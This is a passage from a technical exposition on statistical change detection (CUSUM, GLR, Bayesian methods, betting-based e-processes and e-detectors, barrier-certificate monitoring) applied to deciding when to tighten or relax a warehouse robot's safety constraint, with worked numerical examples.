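A fall takes longer to confirm than a rise between the same two rates. When the bay's risk drops from 0.117 to 0.03, the evidence changes sign: a near miss now subtracts 1.361 from the score and a safe step adds 0.094. The average gain per step is

$$0.97 \times 0.094 - 0.03 \times 1.361 = 0.050 ,$$

and the delay is about 183 steps instead of 121. The same asymmetry holds for any two rates that add up to less than 1.

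A rise in risk can be detected in fewer steps than a fall, because the only evidence of a fall is the absence of near misses. Most steps were safe even when the bay was dangerous, so each safe step is weak evidence that the risk has fallen. Seven near misses in a row would be enough to signal the rise, but the robot needs at least 99 safe steps to signal the fall, even if the danger has vanished completely. A test designed for a risk of exactly zero would get slightly more evidence from each safe step, but would still need 75 of them.

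The delay is even longer when the bay was not very dangerous to begin with. If the crew moves out and the rate falls from 0.03 to 0.003, CUSUM needs about 450 steps in the bay, or 4,500 steps in total if the robot spends 10% of its time there.

### When the rates are unknown

The managers can usually estimate the old rate from a reference period, but they can't know the new one in advance. A wrong guess can leave CUSUM almost unable to detect the change. If the test is designed for a rise to 0.117, its score increases on average only when the true rate exceeds about 0.065. If the risk in the bay doubles to 0.06, the score still tends to drift down, and only an unlikely cluster of near misses triggers an alarm.

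One remedy is to design the test for the smallest rise that matters. A CUSUM test designed for a rise to 0.06 detects it in about 764 steps and detects a rise to 0.117 in about 173, compared with 121 for a test designed for 0.117. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) analyses this approach in general and derives a bound on the increase in delay. Here the delay for the larger rise is 43% longer, which seems acceptable if it avoids missing the smaller one.

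The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates the rates from the data instead. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, developed a version for observations between 0 and 1 that needs neither rate in advance. After $n$ observations it tries every possible change point $s$ and compares the averages on either side with the overall average:

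$$\max_{s} \; \big\{ s\,\mathrm{kl}(a_s, m) + (n-s)\,\mathrm{kl}(b_s, m) \big\}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the average of the first $s$ observations, $b_s$ is the average of the rest, $m$ is the overall average, and $\mathrm{kl}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with the given rates. The test raises an alarm when this quantity exceeds a threshold that grows slowly with $n$. With the threshold in their proof, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$, however long the test runs. That is a stronger promise than a low false-alarm rate. (E-processes, running measures of evidence that stay valid however often someone checks them, offer the same kind of promise.)

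Besson and colleagues found the proven threshold somewhat conservative in simulations and recommend $\log(n^{3/2}/\delta)$ in practice. With $\delta = 0.01$ and 1,000 steps of earlier data from the bay, the test would need roughly 300 steps to detect the rise to 0.117. This is about two and a half times as long as CUSUM takes when both rates are known, but the comparison is only approximate because the two tests have different guarantees.

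The yes-or-no form of the divergence helps a great deal when costs are rare. A common alternative treats the data as if they had a normal distribution with the largest variance possible for values between 0 and 1, and replaces $\mathrm{kl}(x,y)$ with $2(x-y)^2$. For the rise in the bay, this gives 0.015 instead of 0.076, so each step would provide only a fifth as much evidence of the change. *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) makes an assumption of this kind in its theory. Over 100,000 steps in the bay, with a false-alarm probability of 0.01, its guarantee covers a rise to 0.117 only after about 22,000 steps without a change. A GLR test may well work with less data, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

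GLR has no simple recursion like CUSUM's, so it has to keep the whole record and re-examine it at each step. Lai reduced this computation by searching only a window of recent observations. Besson and colleagues instead ran the test every ten steps and considered only every fifth observation as a possible change point, which had a negligible effect on the rewards their agents earned.

The sliding-window test of Cao, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit*, is simpler. It takes the last $w$ observations, splits them into an older and a newer half, and raises an alarm if the totals differ by more than

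$$b = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, w \log(2KT^2)},$$

where $K$ is the number of options that the agent can choose between and $T$ is the planned length of the run. It needs no estimate of either rate, but it does need a suitable window. With $K = 2$, $T = 20{,}000$ and a window of 800, the threshold is about 92. A rise in the bay from 0.03 to 0.117 adds only about 35 near misses to 400 steps, so the test would almost certainly miss it. The threshold allows for the most variable data possible between 0 and 1, and near misses vary much less.

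### Bayesian detection and the prior on change times

Bayesian online change-point detection, the method of Adams and MacKay, estimates how long ago the last change happened. This time is the run length, and the method keeps a probability for each possible value of it. At each new observation it does the following:

1. For each run length, predict the observation from the data since that supposed change. If the last 1,000 steps in the bay contain 30 near misses, a simple rule that adds one to each count predicts another with probability $31/1002$, or 0.031. If the last 20 contain four, the rule gives $5/22$, or 0.227.
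2. Multiply the probability of each run length by the probability that it gave to what actually happened. Another near miss favours the run of 20 over the run of 1,000 by a factor of about seven, while a safe step favours the longer run slightly.
3. Use the hazard function, the prior on when changes happen, to divide each probability between "the run continues" and "a change has just occurred".
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

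If most of the run-length posterior's weight moves to short run lengths, a change has probably occurred. The posterior also gives an operator a rough time for the change and a measure of uncertainty, which CUSUM's score does not directly provide.

A prior on change times can shorten the delay, because time itself becomes evidence. Veeravalli and Banerjee give the formula for the case where the rates before and after are known and a change has probability $\rho$ at each step:

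$$\text{average delay} \approx \frac{|\log \alpha|}{D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0) + |\log(1-\rho)|} .$$

In this formula $\alpha$ is the probability of a false alarm before the change, not a rate. With $\rho = 0.004$, which Adams and MacKay used for their drilling data, and $\alpha = 0.0001$, the delay for the rise in the bay is about 115 steps, close to CUSUM's 121. For a doubling of the risk on the open floor, the delay is about 2,100 steps, compared with 23,800 for CUSUM.

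Nearly all of this apparently large improvement comes from the prior. By the same formula, a rule that ignored near misses and raised the alarm once the prior alone made a change almost certain would need about 2,300 steps. The alarm on the open floor would therefore reflect a guess about how often conditions change and hardly any evidence of danger. When costs are this rare, managers should check how the alarm time varies with $\rho$ before they let such an alarm trigger the revision of a constraint.

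*Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) adapts the Bayesian method to reinforcement learning. The adapted method keeps a set of forecasters, each of which uses only the data since its own starting time. A forecaster gains weight when it predicts well. New forecasters start with a handicap, roughly one divided by the number of observations since the last restart, which serves as the prior on change times. If any newer forecaster's weight exceeds the oldest one's, the method declares a change, discards the old data and starts again.

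They prove that, with a suitable handicap, the probability of a false alarm before the change is at most $\delta$. As $\delta$ shrinks and the data before the change accumulate, the delay grows in proportion to $\log(1/\delta)$ divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the slowest growth possible. Their agent runs a separate detector for each state-action pair. In simulations on randomly generated Markov decision processes, it earned almost as much reward as an agent that knew the change times in advance.

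The detectors in the published algorithm examine the sequence of states, so they would miss a change in the safety cost alone. This is easy to fix, because a forecaster can also predict whether a near miss occurs. The proofs also assume that the agent's behaviour does not influence when or how the environment changes, which rules out cases such as workers learning to keep clear of a fast robot. Alami and colleagues acknowledge that their detector favours large changes.

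### Comparisons in bandit problems

Most direct comparisons of these detectors come from research on multi-armed bandits. In a bandit problem, which has no states, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward with an unknown average. In the piecewise-stationary version, the averages stay constant between change points. Researchers measure regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the currently best arm.

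Three methods combine a detector with an algorithm of the "upper confidence bound" (UCB) type, which favours arms that could plausibly be the best:

- CUSUM-UCB comes from Liu, Lee and Shroff (2018), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. It estimates each arm's old average from the first $M$ rewards, then looks for a later shift in either direction, ignoring deviations smaller than $\varepsilon$.
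- M-UCB uses the sliding-window test of Cao and colleagues.
- GLR-klUCB uses the GLR test of Besson and colleagues.

All three also make the agent try every arm from time to time, for the same reason that DARLING schedules random actions.

Besson and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated problems with three arms and four evenly spaced changes. In Problem 1, one arm changes at a time, and its average moves by at least 0.3 with each change. In Problem 2, all the arms change together, and at least one average moves by 0.2 or more each time. The researchers gave every method the same underlying algorithm, klUCB, to make the comparison fair. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs of 20,000 steps. A restart means the detector raised an alarm and the agent discarded data.

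| Method | Regret, Problem 1 | Restarts | Regret, Problem 2 | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| klUCB with known change times | 84 | 4 | 95 | 4 |
| klUCB without a detector | 998 | 0 | 541 | 0 |
| GLR, increasing exploration | 460 | 2.1 | 443 | 4 |
| GLR, constant exploration | 609 | 2.5 | 501 | 4 |
| CUSUM ($M=200$, $\varepsilon=0.1$) | 646 | 5 | 520 | 8.6 |
| CUSUM ($M=400$, $\varepsilon=0.05$) | 752 | 11.1 | 534 | 15.1 |
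| Sliding window ($w=200$) | 612 | 1.9 | 1813 | 0 |
| Sliding window ($w=800$) | 623 | 1.8 | 1237 | 0.6 |

GLR had the lowest regret of the three detectors on both problems, but little of its lead on Problem 1 came from better detection. The leading version of GLR increases its exploration over time, so it spends fewer early steps on trial choices. When GLR explores at the same constant rate as the others, its regret is 609, almost the same as the sliding window's 612. A version of klUCB that has no detector and forgets old rewards also came close to GLR, with a regret of 465 compared with GLR's 457.

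The restart counts are more informative about detection. Problem 1 has four changes, so a CUSUM test that restarts 11.1 times must be raising many false alarms. In runs of 100,000 steps, the same setting produced 28.5 restarts. The counts for Problem 2 are harder to compare, because CUSUM-UCB restarts each arm separately and the other methods in the table restart all arms at once. The sliding window with $w = 200$ missed every change in Problem 2, because at this run length its threshold requires an average to move by about 0.46 between the two halves of the window.

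These results depend on tuning, and each group of researchers found its own method best. Cao and colleagues reported that M-UCB at least halved regret compared with the best competing method in their experiments, one of which used Yahoo! click data. Still, GLR has an advantage in tuning because it requires no guess at the size of the change. Besson and colleagues also found errors in the published analysis of CUSUM-UCB, which leave its theoretical guarantee in doubt. Besson and colleagues' own guarantee requires long gaps between changes, and neither test problem met that condition.

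Regret is also a poor guide to which detector suits a safety constraint. After a false alarm in a bandit problem, the learner only has to relearn some averages. On Problem 2, over 100,000 steps, CUSUM with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ restarted 38.5 times and still had about half the regret of klUCB without a detector. That many alarms would be a serious safety concern if each one could lift a cap on the robot's time in the bay.

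Huang and Veeravalli tested change detectors outside any bandit algorithm. They simulated normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that changes from 0 to 1, running 200,000 trials for each change point. They measured latency, the delay that a detector exceeds in at most 1% of trials, instead of the average delay, and limited the probability of a false alarm over the whole run to 1%. They compared CUSUM, which was given the distributions before and after the change, with two GLR tests, one given only the distribution before the change and the other given neither.

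Detection latency was somewhat longer when the new distribution was unknown, and considerably longer still when the old one was unknown too. The theoretical bounds follow the same order. For a run of 10,000 observations with the change in the last 1,000, the bound is 141 observations if the old distribution is known and 638 if it is not, though the simulated latencies were shorter. A good reference period therefore helps the managers more than a good guess about the next change.

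### Drift and dependent data

The delay guarantees above apply to a sudden change. If the bay's risk instead climbs from 0.03 by 0.0001 with every step the robot takes there, a CUSUM test designed for a risk of 0.117 gains no evidence of a change on average until the risk passes 0.065, after about 350 steps. Without chance fluctuations, its statistic reaches the threshold of 9.21 after about 700 steps, when the risk is 0.10. Fluctuations would usually make the alarm earlier. By step 700, the robot has had about 25 more near misses than it would have had at the old rate, compared with ten more when the risk jumps at once. If the drift is ten times slower, the alarm comes at a lower risk, 0.076, but after about 105 extra near misses.

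A sliding window can miss drift indefinitely. If the near-miss rate rises by 0.0001 per step, the newer half of an 800-step window contains on average 16 more near misses than the older half, while the detection threshold is about 92. This average difference stays the same however high the risk has climbed. Cao and colleagues suggest that a series of small jumps can approximate slow change. This may be adequate for tracking rewards, but each jump can be too small to detect. Liu and colleagues exclude the problem by assuming that every change is at least $3\varepsilon$. To monitor drift, the managers need a reference rate that the detector does not update.

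Dependence between observations mainly threatens the false-alarm guarantee. The basic theory treats steps as independent, but near misses in the bay may cluster. In the earlier lorry example, the risk is 0.11 while workers unload a lorry and 0.01 otherwise, averaging 0.03. During unloading, the statistic of a CUSUM test that doesn't account for lorries rises by about 0.066 per step on average. If unloading lasts for 140 of the robot's steps in the bay, the expected rise is enough to take the statistic from zero past the threshold. If lorries are present for a fifth of the robot's steps in the bay, the test could raise a false alarm about every thousand steps when nothing has changed, although its nominal limit is one in 10,000.

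Lai's extension handles dependence by replacing $f_0(x)$ and $f_1(x)$ with the probabilities of each observation given all earlier ones. The threshold $|\log \alpha|$ still limits false alarms. The delay formula also still holds, with the long-run average of evidence per step in place of the divergence, provided that this average converges after the change regardless of what came before. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, state the theory in this form for an agent's next states and rewards, and base a detector on a multivariate CUSUM.

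For the warehouse, this means comparing each near miss with the expected rate for the recorded state and action, including whether a lorry is present. If the managers can't record the lorries, they can replay long unbroken stretches of the reference period through the detector and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. The higher threshold will also delay real alarms. This method works only if near misses cluster in the reference period as they do in normal operation, so a fortnight without deliveries would be unsuitable.

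## Theory of testing whether cost has passed its limit

A rise in the loading bay's risk from 0.03 to 0.035 is a real change, but managers who accept any risk up to 0.05 don't need an alarm about it. They could instead test whether the expected cost is now above the limit. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) argues for this approach in machine learning generally. Conditions shift all the time, and a monitor that responds to every shift causes delays and expensive interventions even when performance has barely suffered. The paper proposes a warning only when the expected loss has risen by more than a chosen tolerance or has passed a fixed level.

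In a constrained Markov decision process, the fixed level is the cost limit, so the managers don't need a reference period to estimate the old rate. The limit also stays the same while conditions drift, so a slow increase can't escape detection by shifting the reference. But each observation usually provides less evidence, because the new rate is closer to the limit than to the old rate. When the bay's risk is 0.117, a step there provides 0.076 units of evidence against the old rate of 0.03, but only 0.035 against a limit of 0.05.

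### A bet against the limit

Suppose the managers set a separate limit $d$ of 0.05 near misses per step in the bay. They start with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each step in the bay, they bet that its cost will exceed the limit, and the observed cost $c_t$ then changes their wealth to

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\big[1 + \lambda_t (c_t - d)\big], \qquad W_0 = 1 .$$

The size of the bet, $\lambda_t$, may depend only on earlier observations. It must lie between 0 and $1/d$ (here 20) so that wealth never becomes negative. The managers raise an alarm when their wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest false-alarm probability they will tolerate. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) developed bets of this form for any data between 0 and 1. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues,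 2025) uses them to check a deployed model against a fixed risk limit.

If the expected cost is at or below the limit, the bet is fair or unfavourable, and no strategy makes money on average. If it is above the limit, a sensible bet makes wealth grow exponentially. For costs of 0 and 1 with a true rate $p$, the average growth of log wealth per step is

$$p \log\big(1 + \lambda(1-d)\big) + (1-p)\log(1 - \lambda d),$$

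which is largest at $\lambda = (p-d)/\big(d(1-d)\big)$.

With a true rate of 0.117, the best bet is $0.067/0.0475$, or about 1.41. A near miss then multiplies wealth by 2.34, and a safe step multiplies it by 0.929, so log wealth grows by 0.0349 per step on average. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the alarm goes off when wealth reaches 100, which takes about $\ln(100)/0.0349 = 132$ steps in the bay. By then the robot should have had about 15 near misses, compared with six or seven if the rate were exactly at the limit.

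The two multipliers, $0.117/0.05$ and $0.883/0.95$, are the likelihood ratios that CUSUM would use if the limit replaced the old rate. Betting is more useful when costs are graded. If a camera scored each step from 0 to 1 for how close the robot came to someone, computing a likelihood ratio would require the whole distribution of scores, while betting would require only the scores and the limit.

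### Ville's inequality

The false-alarm bound has a short proof. Suppose that the expected cost of every step, given everything observed before it, is at most $d$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[W_t \mid \text{past}] = W_{t-1}\big[1 + \lambda_t\big(\mathbb{E}[c_t \mid \text{past}] - d\big)\big] \le W_{t-1},$$

so wealth never increases on average. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.

Let $\tau$ be the step at which wealth first reaches $1/\alpha$. Suppose the managers stop betting at $\tau$ or at some fixed step $N$, whichever comes first. Choosing when to stop can't turn an unfavourable game into a favourable one (this is the optional stopping theorem), so their expected final wealth is at most 1. But whenever the alarm comes by step $N$, their final wealth is at least $1/\alpha$. Therefore

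$$1 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[W_{\min(\tau,N)}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\, P(\tau \le N),$$

and $P(\tau \le N) \le \alpha$. This holds for every $N$, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$.

This result is Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, who studied betting strategies in his 1939 thesis. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, proves it in this form. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100. The book *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as the version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once. It applies to any e-process, a non-negative process whose expected value under the hypothesis is at most 1 whatever rule decides when to stop. The managers' wealth is an e-process for the hypothesis that cost is within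 its limit.

The survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls the inequality "quite tight" in practice. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) turns it into an equation that accounts for the slack. Some slack comes from overshoot, because the near miss that triggers an alarm takes the managers' wealth to between 100 and 234. If the true rate is exactly 0.05, the probability of a false alarm with the fixed bet of 1.41 is therefore between 0.43% and 1%. There is more slack when the true rate is below the limit, because the bets then lose money on average. At 0.03, the probability of a false alarm is only about 0.01%.

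### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes only that costs lie between 0 and 1 and that the expected cost given the past is at most the limit. The distribution of costs can otherwise take any form and change at every step, so the proof needs no model of how conditions shift. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas allow an adversary to see each bet before choosing the distribution of the next observation, provided that its mean stays at the value under test. The proof therefore also covers workers who react to the robot's driving, a case that the proofs for restarted Bayesian detection exclude.

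The managers may also check their wealth after every step. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm probability has that probability only for a single check of the data. Someone who repeated the test after each new observation would almost certainly get a false alarm eventually. Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm across all the checks together, so the managers can check continuously and extend the run whenever they like.

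However, the condition limits the expected cost of each step given the past, which is stricter than limiting the average. In the example of the unrecorded lorries, the risk is 0.11 during unloading and 0.01 otherwise, and the average is 0.03, well within the limit of 0.05. But after a cluster of near misses, a lorry is probably present, and the expected cost of the next step is above the limit. Over 140 steps of unloading, a bet of 1.41 typically multiplies wealth by about 53. An alarm at that point would correctly indicate that the present risk is above the limit, even though the average is still below it.

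Timans and colleagues deliberately test the present risk. Podkopaev and Ramdas can instead test the average expected loss since monitoring began, for independent observations whose distributions may differ. This test is better suited to a limit on an average, but it reacts slowly. After 1,000 steps at an expected loss of 0.03, the bay would need about 300 steps at 0.117 before the running average passed 0.05, and the test would take even longer to confirm it.

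A limit for the whole warehouse raises the same difficulty. Suppose the limit is 0.006 near misses per step, which is roughly the overall rate if the rate in the bay is 0.05 and the robot spends 10% of its time there. Each time the robot enters the bay in normal conditions, the expected cost of its next step is 0.03, which breaks the condition even though the average cost is within the limit. The managers can avoid this by treating each complete trip as one observation, whose cost is the proportion of its steps that were near misses. They then need to assume only that the expected cost of a trip, given the earlier trips, is within the limit.

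### Choosing the bet

A bet of $\lambda = 1.41$ is best if the new rate is 0.117, but the managers don't know the new rate. With that bet, wealth tends to grow only when the rate exceeds about 0.079, so at a rate of 0.06 it would usually shrink even though the risk is over the limit. The best bet for 0.06 is 0.21, and even that takes about 4,600 steps in the bay to raise the alarm. A bet can also be too large. At a rate of 0.117, wealth tends to shrink once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.55, because the losses on safe steps outweigh the gains. A poor choice of $\lambda$ harms only the delay, because the false-alarm bound holds for every permitted bet.

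Timans and colleagues set the bet from the data:

$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\; \min\left\{\frac{\hat\mu - d}{\hat\sigma^2 + (\hat\mu - d)^2},\; \frac{1}{2d}\right\}\right\},$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the earlier costs. This approximates the bet with the fastest growth and is cheap to compute. It works best when each observation changes wealth only slightly, which is not true of rare, all-or-nothing costs. Even with the exact mean and variance for a rate of 0.117, the formula gives a bet of 0.62, less than half the best one, and the alarm comes after about 174 steps instead of 132.

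Another approach is to divide the initial wealth among bets of different sizes. The total obeys the same false-alarm bound, since each part does. If the managers put half their wealth on a bet of 1.41 and half on a bet of 0.21, the alarm at 0.117 comes at most about 20 steps later, and they no longer risk missing a rise to 0.06 altogether.

### Restarting the bet

The figure of 132 steps applies only if the managers start betting at the moment of the change. In practice they will already have been betting, and losing, for some time. At the old rate of 0.03, a bet of 1.41 reduces log wealth by 0.045 per step, so after 1,000 steps the typical wealth is about $e^{-45}$. Wealth then takes 1,300 steps at the new rate to return to 1, and another 132 to reach 100. The delay bound of Timans and colleagues likewise grows with the time before the change. Their formula for the bet avoids most of the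 loss because it sets the bet to zero while the mean of the earlier costs is below the limit. But after the change, that mean takes about 300 steps to cross the limit, so they suggest using a sliding window of recent observations.

CUSUM solves the equivalent problem by resetting its score at zero. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extend this idea to bets. In their scheme, the managers start a new bet at every step, each with a fresh unit of wealth, and monitor the total. With $L_n = 1 + \lambda(c_n - d)$ for the latest multiplier, the total is

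$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0 .$$

The old bets will have dwindled to almost nothing by the time a change occurs, but a new bet starts then with its full starting wealth. The managers need to store only one number. A CUSUM version, $M_n = L_n \max(M_{n-1}, 1)$, follows only the most successful bet. Shin and colleagues recommend the total when the managers know little about normal conditions. With the same threshold, the total never raises the alarm later than the CUSUM version, and it has the same guarantee.

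The guarantee is weaker than it was for the single bet. An e-detector is a non-negative process whose expected value, when cost stays within the limit, is at most the expected number of steps so far, which is also how much money the managers have put in. At an alarm the total is at least the threshold $b$, so the average time to a false alarm is at least $b$ steps. A threshold of 100 kept the lifetime probability of a false alarm at 1% for the single bet, but now it guarantees only that the first false alarm takes at least 100 steps on average.

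To guarantee 10,000 steps, the managers need a threshold of 10,000, and the delay at a rate of 0.117 becomes about $9.21/0.0349 = 264$ steps. A bound from Shin and colleagues that allows for chance variation limits the worst-case average delay to 337 steps, whenever the change comes. This is close to the best possible. In *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove that no detector can improve on this kind of ratio as the required time between false alarms grows. They also construct a detector that attains it for every new distribution whose mean is above the limit.

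Managers who want to bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm during the run can give the new bets shrinking stakes that add up to at most 1. Shin and colleagues note that this restores the bound, but the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The table compares the schemes for a change from 0.03 to 0.117 after 1,000 steps in the bay. All use a bet of 1.41, and the shrinking stakes are $1/\big(j(j+1)\big)$ at step $j$.

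| Scheme | Threshold | Guarantee while cost is within the limit | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet from the start | 100 | At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 1,430 steps |
| New bets with shrinking stakes | 100 | At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 530 steps |
| New bets with stakes of 1 | 10,000 | At least 10,000 steps on average to a false alarm | 264 steps |

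*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that a rule can have a long average time to a false alarm and still raise many of its false alarms at the start. For example, a rule that raised an alarm on the first step half the time, and otherwise waited 20,000 steps, would have an average of about 10,000. E-detectors prevent this because their probability of a false alarm within the first $t$ steps is at most $t/b$, where $b$ is the threshold, as Ramdas (2026) shows in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*. With a threshold of 10,000, that is at most 1% in the first 100 steps and 10% in the first 1,000. Ramdas also shows that steps can be counted in samples the detector collects instead of elapsed time. For the bay, 10,000 steps of monitoring correspond to about 100,000 steps of the robot's work.

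### Testing a barrier function

The same kind of bet can test safety conditions other than a limit on cost. A barrier function $B$ assigns a non-negative number to every state. It is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value does not increase as the system runs. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler in an unfavourable game, so by Ville's inequality a system that starts in state $x_0$ ever becomes unsafe with probability at most $B(x_0)$. Engineers can train a neural network to serve as $B$, but the network may violate these conditions in some states, or the dynamics may change after training.

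Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test whether a learned barrier function still holds during operation. Their null hypothesis is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(x_{t+1}) \mid \text{past}\big] \le B(x_t) \quad \text{at every step.}$$

The change in $B$ replaces the cost minus the limit, so each step multiplies wealth by $1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]$. Keeping $\lambda_t$ at or below $1/B(x_t)$ prevents negative wealth.

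Each episode has a fixed maximum length $K$, and the alarm threshold at step $t$ is $a^{K-t}/\alpha$. When $a = 1$, the threshold is constant, as usual. Early alarms need stronger evidence when $a > 1$, which helps if a drone wobbles after take-off, and weaker evidence when $a < 1$. The main theorem shows that, for $a \ge 1$, the probability of a false alarm by step $t$ is at most $\alpha\, a^{-(K-t)}$, and so at most $\alpha$ over the whole episode. For $a < 1$, the bound for the episode rises to $\alpha\, a^{-(K-1)}$.

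Their main experiments set $K$ to 400 and $\alpha$ to 5%. A threshold that starts about 55 times higher than usual limits false alarms in the first half of an episode to 0.7%, while one that starts at about a third of the usual level raises the false-alarm bound for the whole episode to 13.6%. This trade-off is unavoidable for thresholds set in advance, because any such threshold that drops below $1/\alpha$ fails to keep the 5% guarantee for some process.

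Early alarms were worthwhile on a robot arm with a learned policy. Cao and colleagues injected faults, such as a rotation of the arm's commands, into 180 runs. Without an alarm, the arm left its safe workspace in 83 of them. Stopping the arm when an alarm went off reduced this to 19 runs with $a < 1$ and 40 with $a = 1$. Some of the remaining exits took fewer than 40 steps, too few for the evidence to accumulate. The early stops hardly reduced the number of tasks the arm completed, since it completed few under these faults anyway.

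An alarm from this monitor is evidence that the barrier function is invalid, but it doesn't mean the system will become unsafe. In another of their simulations, added noise made the barrier function invalid, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but the system never became unsafe. An alarm also doesn't imply that anything has changed, because a learned barrier function can be invalid from the start.

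### Too high, for unknown reasons

When each observation is a complete trip, the expected return on a bet depends only on the mean cost, so a test of the cost limit can also raise the same alarm for a more dangerous bay and for a blocked aisle. The managers would learn that the robot's current policy exceeds the cost limit, but not whether to restrict its time in the bay or clear the aisle.

The absence of an alarm is also ambiguous, because the cost may be within its limit or the evidence may still be too weak. Only a bet in the opposite direction can show that the cost is low enough to relax a constraint. Even when the cost is within the limit, a rule can be obsolete without the test detecting it, as when the crew moves from the bay to the open floor without changing the mean cost.

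## Choosing error rates for tightening and for relaxing a constraint

A false alarm that relaxes the cap on the robot's time in the loading bay is worse than one that tightens it, and missing a rise in risk is worse than missing a fall. It therefore makes little sense to use the same false-alarm rate for both kinds of revision. The managers can derive separate error rates from the losses each mistake would cause.

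### Thresholds from expected loss

The general rule for decisions with unequal losses is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). That action may suit the less probable state of the world. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Call the bay dangerous if its rate of near misses is above the managers' limit of 0.05. Suppose they judge that wrongly lifting the cap is 99 times as bad as wrongly keeping it:

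| | Bay is dangerous | Bay is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Cap in place | 0 | 1 |
| Cap lifted | 99 | 0 |

If $p$ is the probability that the bay is dangerous, the expected loss is $1-p$ with the cap and $99p$ without it. The cap is the better choice when

$$99p > 1-p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{1+99} = 0.01 .$$

The managers should therefore tighten once the probability of danger passes 0.01, and relax only once the probability of safety passes 0.99.

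These thresholds require very different amounts of evidence. Suppose the managers are comparing a dangerous rate of 0.117 near misses per step with a safe rate of 0.03. Two near misses within a few steps justify the cap, even if the managers start out 99.9% sure that the bay is safe. If they start out 90% sure that it is dangerous, they need 73 safe steps in a row to justify lifting the cap.

When a test with a 1% false-alarm probability recommends lifting the cap, the probability that the bay is safe can be well below 99%. Suppose the bay is safe 5% of the times the managers test it, and the test recommends lifting the cap in 80% of safe cases and 1% of dangerous ones. Then 19% of its recommendations to lift the cap are wrong. Reducing this to 1%, while still recommending lifting the cap in 80% of safe cases, would require the test to do so in at most about 0.04% of dangerous ones. The managers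 therefore need to estimate how often the bay becomes safe, as well as the losses.

The managers can also postpone the decision and collect more data. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) states the usual objective for this case, which is to minimise

$$P(\text{false alarm}) + c\,\mathbb{E}[\text{delay}],$$

where $c$ is the loss from one step of delay, measured against the loss from a false alarm. When the alarm tightens a constraint, $c$ is large, because people are in danger during the delay and a false alarm is cheap. When it relaxes one, $c$ is small, so it pays to wait for strong evidence.

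### When the losses are guesses

Nobody can measure precisely how many lost deliveries are as bad as a near miss. If the true ratio of losses is 999 and the managers assume 99, they will lift the cap at a 1% probability of danger, when lifting it is still ten times as bad as keeping it. Requiring ten times stronger evidence that the bay's rate has fallen from 0.117 to 0.03 takes only about 46 more steps in the bay, which is a short delay when data are plentiful. It therefore seems sensible to use the high end of the plausible range for the ratio when deciding whether to relax a constraint.

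Inconsistent accounting is a separate source of error. Elkan's example is a table of losses, published with a set of German credit data, that assigns a loss of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. Elkan describes two groups of four customers whose results for the bank differ by 8, but the table gives a difference of 6. The table still gives the right threshold for refusing a loan, because the threshold depends only on the difference in loss between approving and refusing each kind of customer.

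The managers could easily get such a difference wrong. If lifting the cap lets the robot spend 40% of its steps in a bay with a near-miss rate of 0.117, it will have 47.4 near misses per 1,000 steps. But it would have had 12.6 with the 10% cap in place, so lifting the cap adds only 34.8.

The loss also depends on how long the mistake lasts. A CUSUM test that needs 121 steps in the bay to detect the danger would raise the alarm after about 300 total steps, and the robot would have had 10.5 extra near misses by then. A good detector for tightening therefore reduces the loss from a wrong relaxation, and the managers can't set the loss ratio without knowing how quickly they would discover the mistake.

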